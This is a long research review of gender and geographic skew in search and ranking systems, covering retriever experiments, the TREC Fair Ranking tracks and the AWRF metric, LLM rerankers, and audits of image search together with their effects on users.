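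In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested retrievers with pairs of passages that differed only in the answer. For "What is the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy?", one passage gave India and the other gave Bulgaria. They also measured which country the retriever's underlying language model assigned a higher probability before it was given either passage. For each of eight retrievers, they used 1,000 examples in which the model assigned the recorded answer the higher probability.

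In a second test, the passage with the expected answer was irrelevant to the question. It said that Roy died in India, while the other passage said that Roy has Bulgarian citizenship, which does address the question. A retriever that follows the question should never choose the first passage.

| Retriever | Chose the expected answer (no preference = 50%) | Chose it in an irrelevant passage (ideal = 0%) |
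|---|---|---|
| Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever | 62.5% | 36.6% |
| Contriever | 72.3% | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 91.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 4 billion parameters | 90.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 8 billion parameters | 94.6% | 65.0% |

The results in the second column are harder to excuse than those in the first, where the expected answer was the recorded fact and the alternative usually wasn't. The preference was generally stronger in the newer and larger models, and Avigad and colleagues expect it to grow as the underlying language models learn more.

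Their last test is the closest to a search for "famous doctor". It uses real passages instead of templates, and questions from QAMPARI, a set in which each question has many correct answers. For each question, they compared an answer that the language model ranked among its five most likely with correct answers that it ranked below twentieth. All the retrievers placed evidence for the likely answer higher on average. The passages aren't matched, so a familiar answer might also do better because more passages mention it, which would have the same effect on someone searching for a doctor.

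### From fame to gender and region

These findings suggest that a ranker could add skew without responding to gender or country, by favouring people who appear often in its training text. Those people are more often male and Western, as the counts of Wikipedia biographies showed, so women and non-Western people would make up a smaller share of its top ten than of the relevant biographies.

Imagine 1,000 relevant biographies, 200 of them about women. Of these, 250 are about well-documented people, including 25 women, and the other 750 include 175 women. A ranker that ignored fame would give women 20% of the top ten on average. If each well-documented person were four times as likely as anyone else to reach the top ten, women's share would be

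$$\frac{4\times25+175}{4\times250+750}=16\%$$

If only well-documented people could reach the top results, women's share would be 10%. A preference for fame alone can't lower the share further in this example, so if a ranker gave women 5%, something else must also be affecting its results. A test that swapped pronouns would show no gap in any of these cases, because the ranker responds to who the person is.

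No published study appears to have tested this whole chain. The tests of fame do not report results by gender and region, and the matched-gender tests use short texts, most of which are not about a specific person. A direct test would rank real biographies for neutral queries, then compare women and men who have similar amounts of text and similar numbers of links. If the gap disappeared, fame would explain it; otherwise, the cause would be something else in the biographies or the ranker.

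Whether favouring well-documented people is a fault depends on the query. It is a fault for "doctor who worked on malaria", where each relevant person is an equally good answer, but less clearly so for "famous doctor", where fame is part of the question.

### Names and countries in language models

Evidence on names and places comes mainly from tests of language models rather than tests of rankings. *What is in a name?* (2025) compared stories using models that turn text into vectors. For most of the models, a story with the opposite meaning but the same character name, Alejandro, was closer to the original than the same story with different names. Names can outweigh content in such comparisons. Because names often signal gender and origin, this could introduce skew, but the example doesn't show which names would benefit.

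Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, studied country names in BERT, the starting point for many neural rankers. How often a country's name appeared in the training text correlated at 0.82 with the size of its economy. BERT also tended to give rarely mentioned countries less distinct vectors. Haiti's was very similar to those of 59 other countries, and France's to those of 21. Frequency explained only 8% of the variation in distinctiveness.

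They also hid country names in Wikipedia sentences and asked BERT to fill them in. It was right 42% of the time for frequently mentioned countries and 26% for rarely mentioned ones. The ten countries it guessed most often made up 25% of its guesses, and the ten it guessed least often made up 2%. Two related models, one trained on many languages and one on far more text, behaved similarly.

A retriever built on such a model might confuse Haitian doctors with doctors from other countries more easily than it would confuse French doctors. A matched test could check this by changing "Haitian" to "French" in a biography and comparing the two versions' scores for the query "famous doctor". *Grep-BiasIR* has no versions that vary by country.

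## Tests on Wikipedia articles with recorded gender and region

Researchers can use Wikipedia to test rankers for gender and geographic skew without guessing a person's gender or region from the wording of a passage. They can run a ranker on real biographies, look up each person's gender and region in Wikidata, and compare how much exposure each group received.

Most work of this kind uses material from the Fair Ranking tracks at TREC. In 2021 and 2022, research teams ran their own systems on the same queries, and the organisers scored the results. This is the closest evidence to a search for "famous doctor", although the tracks addressed a somewhat different question.

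### What the systems had to find

The imagined user coordinates a WikiProject, a group of volunteers who maintain Wikipedia's articles on one subject. The coordinator wants to give other editors a list of articles that need work. Exposure here means attention from people who can improve an article, and the organisers wanted neglected subjects to get their share of it.

Each query is a list of keywords for one WikiProject, such as "agriculture, crops, livestock, forests, farming" (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023, *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track*). Teams returned 1,000 articles for each of 49 test queries in 2021, and 500 for each of 50 in 2022. NIST assessors judged relevance in 2021, while in 2022 an article counted as relevant if the WikiProject had tagged it.

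These topics mix biographies with articles about places, events and objects. For five of the 2022 topics, Ekstrand and colleagues report the share of relevant articles with no recorded gender, which ranges from 1% to 89%. Nearly all of these articles are not about a person. Articles are also marked only as relevant or not, so an obscure physician counts as much as Joseph Lister. A ranker that ignored fame would not score lower for it in these tests, but it would do badly on the query "famous doctor".

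In 2022, topics had nearly 55,000 relevant articles on average, so a system that returns 500 of them can show almost any mix of people without including an irrelevant article.

### How AWRF compares exposure with a target

AWRF, or attention-weighted rank fairness, takes three steps:

1. Each result gets a weight that depends on its place *i* in the list. Adding up the weights of a group's results, and dividing by the total, gives the group's share of exposure, *p*.
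2. Each group also gets a target share, *t*. For gender and region, the target is the average of the group's share among the relevant articles and an outside share.
3. The score is 1 minus the distance between the two sets of shares.

In symbols, with *m* as the midpoint between *p* and *t* for each group:

$$v_i=\frac{1}{\log_2\max(i,2)}\qquad t_g=\tfrac12\,(\text{relevant share}_g+\text{outside share}_g)$$

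$$\text{AWRF}=1-\frac12\sum_g\left(p_g\ln\frac{p_g}{m_g}+t_g\ln\frac{t_g}{m_g}\right)$$

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. The published formula does not specify the base of the logarithm. The examples below use the natural logarithm because it fits the size of the published scores.

For example, suppose three pages of search results each list ten biographies of doctors, with other genders left out for simplicity. The exposure weights for the ten places are 1, 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39, 0.36, 0.33, 0.32 and 0.30, for a total of 5.25. Page A has three women, in places 4, 7 and 10, so their share of exposure is (0.50 + 0.36 + 0.30) / 5.25, or 22%. Page B has the same three women in places 2, 3 and 6, and their share is 38%. Page C has only men, so women's share is 0%. If women are 20% of the relevant biographies and the outside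 share is 50%, the target for women's share of exposure is 35%.

| Target share for women | Page A (22%) | Page B (38%) | Page C (0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant biographies (20%) | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.925 |
| Average of the two (35%) | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.860 |
| Equal shares (50%) | 0.957 | 0.993 | 0.784 |

Page A is better by the first target, and page B is better by the other two. Page A favours women by two percentage points relative to the first target, but favours men by 13 and 28 points relative to the others.

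The scores also cluster near the top of the scale. A page with no women gets 0.86 against the averaged target, so a very lopsided page can score 0.9 for gender. AWRF also does not show the direction of a gap. Against the 35% target, a page where women received 49% of the exposure would score 0.990, the same as page A.

### The case for each target

If each group's target share of the ranking equals its share of the relevant articles, a ranker can meet the target by adding no skew of its own. This doesn't require lowering relevance, and any shortfall comes from the ranker rather than the collection. Ekstrand and colleagues object that this target rewards systems for reproducing Wikipedia's existing biases. The target also depends on complete relevance labels, and WikiProjects miss many articles that belong to them.

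A target based on world population, or on equal shares for women and men, doesn't inherit those biases. It suits a searcher who wants to see the range of people who have done something. But Ekstrand and colleagues point out that it ignores real differences in who is relevant to a topic. Also, no ranker can return articles that nobody has written, and today's population is a poor guide for topics where most of the relevant people are dead.

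The organisers chose the average as a compromise. They set the outside share for gender at 49.5% women, 49.5% men and 1% everyone else. For region they used shares of the world's population, by continent in 2021 and by smaller region in 2022. One practical advantage of the average is that it penalises both a ranker that copies Wikipedia and one that ignores the topic. However, nothing in the data supports weighting the two halves equally, and a poor score can come from the ranker, the collection or both.

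Suppose the relevant articles for a topic had the same regional mix as English Wikipedia's biographies as a whole. Counts from the 2021 collection, in which people linked to two continents count twice, would then give these targets:

| Region | Share of biographies | Share of world population | Averaged target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Northern America | 31% | 5% | 18% |
| Asia | 13% | 60% | 37% |
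| Latin America and the Caribbean | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Oceania | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| Africa | 4% | 16% | 10% |

If a ranking gave people from Asia 15% of the exposure, that share would be slightly above the figure in the first column, 45 percentage points below the second and 22 below the third.

The compromise can be demanding for gender too. For one 2022 topic, mostly about athletes, Ekstrand and colleagues' published targets imply that women were about 2% of the people in the relevant articles, while the averaged target is 26%. To meet it, a system would have to give the average woman's article about 16 times the exposure of the average man's. That might suit a project whose articles on sportswomen need attention, but it would be an odd standard for a search engine whose user wanted the sport's best-known players.

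The relevant share of women for "famous doctor" would depend on who counts as famous, and the tracks did not need a definition of fame. The share among all physicians with an article would be the wrong figure, because women make up a smaller share of the best-known people.

### Missing labels

Wikidata records a gender for 99.98% of the people with a Wikipedia biography, but only 74% of all the people in Wikidata have a country of citizenship. These figures cover different sets of people, but region is also less complete than gender within the collection. In 2021, about 27% of the biographies had no continent, even though the organisers also used Wikidata properties other than citizenship.

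In the 2021 counts, 28% of men's biographies lacked a continent, compared with 25% of women's. Ekstrand and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the gaps are more common for some parts of the world. If they are, they distort the scores. For example, if a search returned three Nigerian physicians and Wikidata had a country for only one of them, AWRF would count one African physician and put the other two in an "unknown" group.

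The gender labels are nearly complete but imperfect. Volunteers assign them from published sources, and the track's organisers merged all identities other than male and female into one group, which held 571 of the 1.85 million articles with a recorded gender in 2022. The organisers advise great care with the gender data, particularly outside the track's own task.

Still, recorded labels were a large improvement on the track's earlier material. In 2020 teams ranked academic papers and had to infer the authors' characteristics. Feng, Saelid and colleagues (2020), in *University of Washington at TREC 2020 Fairness Ranking Track*, guessed gender from first names and country from email addresses, affiliations and web searches. They could not infer gender for 21.7% of the 31,975 authors or country for 40.5%. They assigned the missing labels at random, in proportion to the labels they had inferred.

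### Results from 2021: fairer exposure at little cost

In 2021 the organisers scored region and gender together. They told the teams about region in advance but not that gender would be the second attribute. One team submitted both a relevance-only run and a run that reordered its results to spread exposure across regions and an attribute it had inferred. The pair is useful because both runs came from the same group:

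| Run | AWRF | nDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered for fairness | 0.830 | 0.207 |
| Relevance only | 0.656 | 0.212 |

AWRF rose by 0.17 while nDCG fell by only 0.005. This is possible when many articles are relevant to a query, but a query with only ten relevant articles would leave much less room for reordering. The official score, AWRF times nDCG, was 0.176 for the reordered run (95% confidence interval 0.145 to 0.212) and 0.137 for the other (0.113 to 0.165), so the intervals overlap. The combined score doesn't separate the gain due to region from the gain due to gender.

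In the same table, two runs from another team had an nDCG of 0.0035, which means they found almost nothing relevant. Their AWRF was still about 0.62, only 0.04 below the relevance-only run. A nearly useless ranking can have a respectable fairness score, so AWRF means little without nDCG.

### Results from 2022: a neural run ahead of BM25

In 2022 the organisers added more attributes, including occupation, the article's popularity and the region its sources come from. Some runs again ranked by relevance alone. One of them, whose scores are identical to those of a run named after the neural retriever ColBERT-PRF, reached an AWRF of 0.525, compared with 0.472 for a BM25 run. The neural run's results were also more relevant, with an nDCG of 0.604 against 0.566.

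Taken alone, this suggests that the neural ranker spread exposure more fairly. The organisers also scored each attribute separately, and the result for gender was different. Each of these scores is AWRF multiplied by nDCG, which favours the run with the more relevant ranking. Dividing by each run's average nDCG removes most of that advantage, but the results are rough because a ratio of averages is not the average of the ratios.

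| Attribute | Neural run | BM25 run |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the article | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Region of the sources | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Region of the subject | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Occupation | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The neural run has its largest lead on popularity. The two runs are nearly equal on the subject's region, but the neural run is clearly further from the target on gender.

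That last result may reflect gender skew, or only how many biographies each run returned. In 2022 the organisers treated "unknown" as a separate group, which contains every article that is not about a person. A run that returns too many or too few biographies therefore loses points on gender, even if it balances women and men perfectly. It would lose points on occupation for the same reason, and the gender and occupation scores are almost identical in both runs. The published scores are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

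The first page also has little effect on these scores, because AWRF's weights give the first ten of 500 results only about 7% of the exposure. A run could place ten men at the top and make up for it further down, where a coordinator working through a long list would look but a person searching for a doctor would not.

### Varying the order from one search to the next

Equally relevant articles can get equal exposure only if their order varies, so both tracks had a second task in which teams submitted 100 rankings for each query, as if 100 editors had run the same search. The organisers scored these rankings by expected exposure, the average attention each article receives across them. Articles that needed more work counted as more relevant.

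With γ as the list of average exposures by group and γ* as the list of targets, the loss is the squared distance between them, and lower is better:

$$\text{loss}=\gamma\cdot\gamma-2\,\gamma\cdot\gamma^*+\gamma^*\cdot\gamma^*$$

The first term grows when exposure is concentrated in a few groups. The second rewards giving exposure to the groups that should have it. The third is the same for every system.

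In 2021 the team that had gained a lot by reordering single lists did worse when it tried this with 100 rankings. Its relevance-only run had a loss of 15.7, and its fairness-aware runs had losses of 27 to 29. Incomplete judgements may partly explain this. Assessors read only the first five results of the first 25 rankings in each submission, and only for about three-quarters of the queries, so a system with more varied results probably had fewer of its articles judged.

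In 2022 the same team's best run cut the loss to 1.12, about half the 2.22 of its relevance-only run. But a system that returned nothing would have had a loss equal to the third term, which was only about 0.14 that year, and every submitted run did worse than that. The many new attributes had split the target into tiny pieces, so the score depended almost entirely on the first term, which is lowest when exposure is spread as thinly as possible. The run that gave the most exposure to the right groups finished second to last.

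### Language models as rankers, in arranged pools

The tracks scored complete systems. To isolate the ranking step, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Rank Fairly?*, built a pool of 200 articles for each query from the tracks' data. They sorted each pool into four blocks by relevance and group, in an order that deliberately favoured one group. They compared women with men for gender, and non-Europeans with Europeans for region.

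The tests covered four language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B) and two older neural rerankers, MonoT5 and MonoBERT. The rerankers processed the full text of each article, while the language models received only the titles and had to rely on information learned in training about each subject. The measure is the average exposure of articles about women divided by that of articles about men, so 1 means equal exposure.

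| Ranker | Neutral query | Query mentions "male" | Query mentions "female" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoT5 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.94 |
| MonoBERT | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.49 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.26 |

With neutral queries, every ranker gave women and men nearly equal exposure. The ratios for region were also close to 1, between 0.93 and 1.04. When the query named a group, the gaps became large, especially for the two rerankers. The group word in the prompt template describes the searchers ("female WikiProject coordinators"), not the people they want to read about, so a ranker that responds by moving up articles about women is treating the searchers' gender as part of the topic.

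The near-equal exposure for neutral queries is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks, because a random order would also give a ratio near 1. Relevant articles filled only about 12% of the top twenty places for the language models and about 18% for the rerankers. MonoT5's share rose to 52% when the query mentioned "female" and fell to 8% when it mentioned "male", which suggests that the relevant articles in these pools were mostly about women. If so, a better ranker would have given women more exposure even with a neutral query, and the near-equal ratios would partly reflect poor ranking.

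Wang and colleagues also showed the language models two articles at a time, one from each group, and asked which was more relevant. They asked about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. In the table, 1 again means no preference, and higher numbers mean the model more often preferred the woman or the non-European.

| Model | Women to men, both relevant | Women to men, both irrelevant | Non-Europeans to Europeans, both relevant (2022 topics) | The same (2021 topics) |
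|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.02 | 1.66 | 0.96 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4 | 1.10 | 1.44 | 1.23 | 1.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.42 | 0.87 | 1.68 | 1.60 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.87 | 3.16 | 1.51 | 1.80 |

A model that appeared balanced when ranking a long list could still strongly favour one group when choosing between two articles. When both articles were relevant, Mistral chose the man more than twice as often as the woman, while Llama 2 had almost the opposite preference. Most of the models favoured non-Europeans among relevant articles, but this preference often reversed among irrelevant ones, where the ratios for region ranged from 0.65 to 1.10.

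The percentages behind these ratios don't add up to 100. When GPT-3.5 compared two relevant articles on the gender topics, it consistently chose the man's in 24.1% of cases and the woman's in 24.5%. The rest are presumably pairs for which its answer changed when the order of the articles did. If so, an article's position in the prompt mattered more than its subject's gender. Fine-tuning Mistral on balanced pairs brought its ratios closer to 1 but made its answers less consistent when the order changed. A model that chose at random would also have ratios close to 1.

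All four language models date from 2023 or earlier, and each figure comes from a single run. The pools also remove any skew that first-stage retrieval could add, so the results apply only to the choice among articles already retrieved.

### A fairness score that hardly moves

In the newest study on this material, from March 2026, Samuel and colleagues tested whether rerankers that write out their reasoning before scoring a document are fairer than those that don't. They compared three of each kind on the 2022 topics. A language model first rewrote the keyword lists as ordinary queries, turning "Sailing, ocean, sailboat, paddle" into "basic overview of sailing and types of sailboats". Each reranker then reordered the top 500 articles from several first-stage retrievers, and the researchers evaluated only the first ten results.

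In this experiment, fairness as measured by AWRF barely changed (0.333 to 0.353), while relevance as measured by nDCG ranged from 0.247, for BM25 with keywords, to 1.000, for two rerankers that started from a near-ideal list. Samuel and colleagues conclude that reasoning neither helps nor harms fairness, and that rerankers keep the fairness of the list they receive. An equivalence test supported the second conclusion.

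The measure, however, had almost no room to move. The 2022 design treats every combination of eight attributes as a separate group:

$$21\times21\times4\times33\times4\times4\times4\times3=11{,}176{,}704$$

One group might be women writers from Western Africa whose articles cite sources from Western Europe, have few readers, exist only in English, date from 2012 to 2016 and have titles starting with A to D. Ten articles can fall into only a tiny fraction of these groups, even when one article counts towards several, so no page of ten can cover most of the target.

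If a page and its target have no groups in common, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.693, and AWRF is 0.307, the lowest possible score. All the scores in the study are just above this minimum. Ten articles about men, or ten about women, would also score just above it.

The equivalence test had the same problem and could hardly have found a difference. It counted two rankings as equivalent if their average AWRF differed by less than 0.05, but the systems' scores span only 0.020. Even a ranking at the floor would be within 0.05 of the highest score in the study.

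The scores for individual attributes have far fewer groups and are more informative. They are again multiplied by nDCG, which Samuel and colleagues consider harmless because most of the rerankers had an nDCG close to 1. It matters for the starting list, at 0.886, and for RankLLaMA, at 0.825. Dividing it out gives these rough figures:

| Order of results | nDCG | Gender | Region of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
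| Near-ideal starting list | 0.886 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| RankLLaMA | 0.825 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-Reranker (reasoning) | 0.923 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| RankZephyr | 0.972 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Rank1 (reasoning) | 0.996 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| ReasonRank (reasoning) | 1.000 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| MonoT5 | 1.000 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

In the published scores, MonoT5 scores higher on gender than the list it reranked, at 0.901 against 0.868. After the division it scores lower, at 0.90 against 0.98. Rerankers with higher relevance tend to be further from the gender target, rather than keeping the fairness of the input.

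As with the 2022 runs, the most likely cause is the number of biographies on the page. Samuel and colleagues print the top ten results for the sailing query. Five of the ten titles in the near-ideal list are people's names. The lists from BM25 and Rank1 contain only boats, companies and overview articles such as "Outline of sailing". Such articles suit a query that asks for a basic overview, but a page without people gets a poor gender score.

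Every reranker scored lowest on the subject's region. Samuel and colleagues suggest that an article's text often doesn't mention where its subject comes from, so a reranker can't take it into account. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is the design of the target, which would keep even a ranker with no geographic preference from scoring 1. For attributes such as the first letter of the title, the target is just the mix among the relevant articles, so a ranker that mirrors that mix scores 1. For region, half of the target is based on world population. If the relevant articles had the regional mix of English Wikipedia's biographies shown earlier, a ranker that mirrored it would score about 0.95 by continent. The 2022 track used 20 smaller regions plus "unknown", and ten results can't match shares spread over so many.

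### Why the male skew on MS MARCO is missing here

Word counts from 2020 showed neural rankers favouring men more than BM25 did, but later counts on the same queries showed the opposite. In tests on Wikipedia, a neural run was fairer overall than BM25, language models gave women and men almost equal exposure, and six rerankers scored nearly the same. These findings appear to conflict with the 2020 result, mostly because the studies measured different things.

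The 2020 measure has a sign, so it shows which gender a ranker favours. AWRF measures only a distance, so its scores cannot show whether a ranker favours men on every topic. Overall AWRF also combines gender with attributes such as popularity and article age, so a gain on those can hide a loss on gender, as in the 2022 neural run.

The studies' queries differ just as much. Rekabsaz and Schedl chose the roughly 3% of MS MARCO queries with the most gendered results, where any skew would be easiest to see. WikiProject topics are broad, and many of their relevant articles have nothing to do with people. The one study that reports a direct ratio of women's to men's exposure used a mix of candidates fixed by the researchers, so it could not measure skew that arises when a system searches the whole collection.

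Word counts and Wikidata labels also measure different things. A generic "he" or a mention of someone's father changes a word count but not a Wikidata label, so a ranker could favour male wording and still treat biographies of women and men alike, or treat them differently without favouring male wording.

The data for a fairer comparison already exist. The organisers deposited the 2022 runs and relevance labels in the TREC archives, and the collection includes gender labels. For each topic, a researcher could take only the biographies in a run's first ten results, calculate women's share of the exposure, and subtract women's share of the relevant biographies. The result would exclude articles that are not about people and show how much skew the system itself adds, and in which direction. The same calculation could be done for each region, though it would miss people whose region Wikidata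 does not record.

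## Audits of search services and experiments with their users

Researchers can run an open ranker on any collection they choose, but with Google or Bing they can only send queries and record the results, a method called an audit. An audit captures the results a searcher sees, which reflect the combined effect of the world, the web and the ranker. Because outsiders cannot see the ranker, an audit can rarely separate ranker skew from collection skew, and it cannot establish whether a neural model or a word-matching formula caused a gap.

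Most audits of gender use image search, because people can label the gender that a photograph appears to show. The queries are usually job titles. Any picture of someone in a white coat can answer a search for "doctor", but a search for "famous doctor" should return particular people. None of the studies below tested "famous doctor", so their findings apply to it only indirectly.

### Job titles in image search

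Later researchers usually compare their results with those of Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*. In July 2013, Kay and colleagues downloaded the top 100 Google Images results for 96 job titles, and three crowdworkers labelled the people in each picture. The team kept the 45 titles for which the pictures clearly showed workers of one gender or the other. They dropped "dishwasher", for example, because it returned mostly machines, and "hairdresser" because many pictures also showed the client.

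They then compared women's share of the pictures for each job with women's share of that job in US labour statistics. For a job held equally by women and men, their model predicts that 43.5% of the pictures show women (odds of 0.77 to 1, 95% confidence interval 39% to 48%), which the paper rounds to about 45%. The results also seemed to exaggerate whichever gender was in the majority, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.06). The two effects add up in male-dominated jobs and roughly cancel in female-dominated ones. If the same pattern held for famous doctors, a historically male group, search results for them would have the larger distortion.

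Results for a single query can be much more skewed than the average. Women made up 11% of the people in the results for "CEO" but 27% of US chief executives, according to the University of Washington's press release, *Who's a CEO?* (2015).

Later audits found gaps of a similar size. Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) reports that men were overrepresented in the images for a majority of the jobs it examined, and that women appeared lower on the page than men for many jobs. *An Image of Society* (Metaxa, Gan and colleagues, 2021) found 42% women in the results for a field whose workforce was 50% women, and 16% people of colour for one with 22%. It found little improvement since the 2013 data. The 42% lies inside the 2013 confidence interval, so the two studies also do not show that the gap grew.

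*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), the largest audit, covers all 3,495 categories of people in WordNet, a database of English words, from "neighbour" to "physicist". In August 2020 the researchers collected the top 100 Google images for each category, 349,500 in all, and 6,392 crowdworkers labelled the faces. Of the categories, 685 could be matched to occupations in US labour statistics. On average, women made up 46% of the workers in those occupations and 42.5% of the people pictured, or 0.08 and 0.15 on the paper's scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men).

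These findings do not show that Google's ranking caused the gap. Kay and colleagues say they did not address whether it came from the pictures on the web or from the algorithm. Guilbeault and colleagues' result held after they controlled for an image's position on the page. Their images came most often from personal blogs, followed by business, news and stock-photo sites. They think the skew comes partly from what people choose to post and buy. That points towards collection skew, but an outsider cannot measure how much skew the ranker adds.

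### One repaired query

Feng and Shah (2022) write in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* that Google changed its results for "CEO" and some other jobs after the 2015 study drew attention. Their own search for "CEO" returned a fairly balanced page on both Google and Bing, but when they searched for "CEO United States", almost everyone on the page was a man.

Feng and Shah repeated this with ten occupations from the 2015 study, searching for each with and without "United States" on Google, Baidu, Naver and Yandex, and collected more than 18,000 images. Adding the country changed the share of women on all four services, especially among the top 50 images. The share also differed clearly between "CEO" and "chief executive officer". They conclude that the companies had fixed individual queries rather than the underlying problem.

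Another possible explanation is that the added words change which images fit the query. A picture of any office worker can illustrate "CEO", but "CEO United States" plausibly brings up photographs of real executives, who are mostly men. The comparison does not distinguish between the two explanations. Both are relevant to "famous doctor", which also refers to real people and which a search company is less likely to have given special attention.

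Audits in which researchers choose the queries may also misrepresent what people normally see. For *Perceptions in Pixels* (Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), 643 US residents let a browser extension record their image searches between August and December 2020. The researchers reran the 54,070 different queries on Google and Bing in August 2022, from one address in Boston. Only 1,481 of the queries, about 3%, were open-ended searches for people, and over 30% of those concerned fashion.

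Crowdworkers labelled the top 15 results for 220 of these queries. Women and men appeared about equally often on both services, but skin tones were much less balanced. On a ten-point scale from light to dark, the second-lightest tone was the most common, and about two-thirds of the images fell in the lightest three. The researchers had no population figures for skin tone and used the middle of the scale as their baseline. They could therefore show that images cluster at the light end, but not how far they depart from any population.

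The near-equal figures for gender may not cover searches like "famous doctor". Gleason and colleagues removed queries that named a person, since the name already determines who appears, and queries for which Google's ordinary results showed an information panel or a row of pictures at the top. The second filter would have excluded "famous doctor" if Google displayed a row of well-known physicians for it.

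### The same word in different countries

For *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (2022), Vlasceanu and Amodio searched Google Images for "person" in 37 countries. They searched in each country's main language and used software that made the request appear to come from that country. They chose "person" because it has a single form even in languages such as Spanish, which has separate words for a male and a female doctor. They compared the share of men in the first 100 results with a World Economic Forum index of gender inequality.

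Countries with more inequality had more men in their search results. The standardised slope was 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.77), and it was 0.50 when the search was repeated three months later in 52 countries. Inequality was therefore associated with 22% of the variation between countries in the first search and 25% in the second. Men made up about 90% of the results in Hungary and Turkey, half in Iceland and Finland, and 30% in Belgium.

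A pattern across countries cannot identify the cause, because language, local websites and users' habits all differ between countries and any of them could affect the results. Guilbeault and colleagues reran their searches from Amsterdam, Bangalore, Frankfurt, Singapore and Toronto and got the same overall findings as in New York. Their categories were English words, whereas Vlasceanu and Amodio changed the language along with the place. The language of a query may therefore matter more than the searcher's location. If so, people in Lagos and Lyon searching for "famous doctor" in English might see similar pages, while someone in Lyon searching in French might see a different one.

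Results also change over time. In the 30 countries that Vlasceanu and Amodio searched in both rounds, the shares of men correlated at 0.60. The first round therefore accounts for only 36% of the variation in the second, although they describe the correlation as high. An audit from a single day can describe an average across many countries reasonably well but be wrong about any one of them.

Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022) explain in *Representativeness and face-ism* that two people can get different results for the same query because of personalisation, unexplained randomness, or events between the searches. To limit these effects, they ran 240 automated browsers, ten for each combination of four search engines, three locations and two browser types. All the browsers sent the query at the same moment with their history cleared, and the researchers repeated the searches five days later.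 For the queries "person" and "intelligent person", the images still favoured men overall. Men's faces also tended to fill more of the picture, which earlier research links to higher ratings of intelligence and ambition.

Parliaments are a better test than occupations because the exact share of women among their members is public. *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation* (Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova, 2026) reports Google Images searches made in 56 countries in August 2023 for the name of each chamber plus the word "person". The images contained 58,343 people. In the results for lower or single chambers, women's average share was 29.2%, which is 21 points below parity but a few points above their share of seats. Worldwide, women held 26.7% of parliamentary seats in 2024. A second audit, of 152,098 images in 11 countries, also found that the results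 broadly mirrored the gender balance of the legislatures.

Women were 42.5% of the candidates on the lists for the 2023 Swiss federal elections, and *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025) also found a close match there, with women's share of the image results only a few percentage points lower. These findings suggest that image search can closely follow the real make-up of a group when, unlike famous doctors, the group is well defined.

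### What a skewed page does to the people who see it

Kay and colleagues also tested whether search results change what people believe. They asked participants what percentage of workers in various jobs were women, waited two weeks, and then showed each participant a page of eight pictures for the same job. The researchers had chosen the number of women on the page. Immediately afterwards, participants estimated the percentage again. The paper does not report how many people took part. Their later estimates followed this equation, in which every quantity runs from 0 to 1:

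$$\text{later}=0.074+0.803\times\text{first estimate}+0.070\times\text{women's share of the page}$$

A participant who first estimated that women made up 30% of a job's workers would say about 31.5% after seeing a page of only men and 38.5% after a page of only women. This difference of seven percentage points is the largest a page could make, though writers often quote the effect as a shift of 7%. If the share of women on a page were five points below their share of the job, roughly the gap in the 2013 audit, the estimate would fall by about a third of a point. Participants' first estimates were fairly accurate, with the real percentages explaining 72% of the variation in them.

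In another experiment, participants picked one of eight pictures to illustrate a job in a presentation and rated the page. They had no general preference for men or women, but they more often picked a person of the job's majority gender, and they rated pages higher when the pictures matched it. This held even after the researchers controlled for how professional each person looked. The preference makes it harder to judge a ranker by user satisfaction. Relevance ratings have a similar problem, since the gender of a text affected them in the experiment by Krieg et al. described earlier.

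Effects are much larger when people know nothing about the job. Vlasceanu and Amodio showed 130 Americans image results for four unfamiliar occupations, which were chandler, draper, peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). For each job, a participant saw either a page with nine men for every woman or an evenly split page. Before seeing the images, most participants guessed that a man was more likely to do the job. After an even page, 58% of answers named a woman as more likely to do it, compared with 31% after a page of mostly men.

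Participants then chose between a male and a female applicant. They picked the woman about 24 percentage points more often after an even page. Two further experiments, with 137 and 128 participants, included pages on which 70% of the people shown were women. After those pages, participants tended to imagine and hire women. In the first experiment, the change in whom participants pictured doing the job statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the effect on hiring (95% confidence interval 47% to 92%).

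By the equation above, raising the share of women on a page from 10% to 50% would move an estimate by less than three points, but here it moved answers by 27 points. Part of the reason is probably that participants had nothing else to go on. The question also asked them to choose between "man" and "woman", which turns a slight leaning into a complete answer. Adults already have a firm idea of who becomes a doctor, so the smaller effect is the better guide for them. A child who has never heard of a famous doctor may respond more like the participants who had never heard of a peruker.

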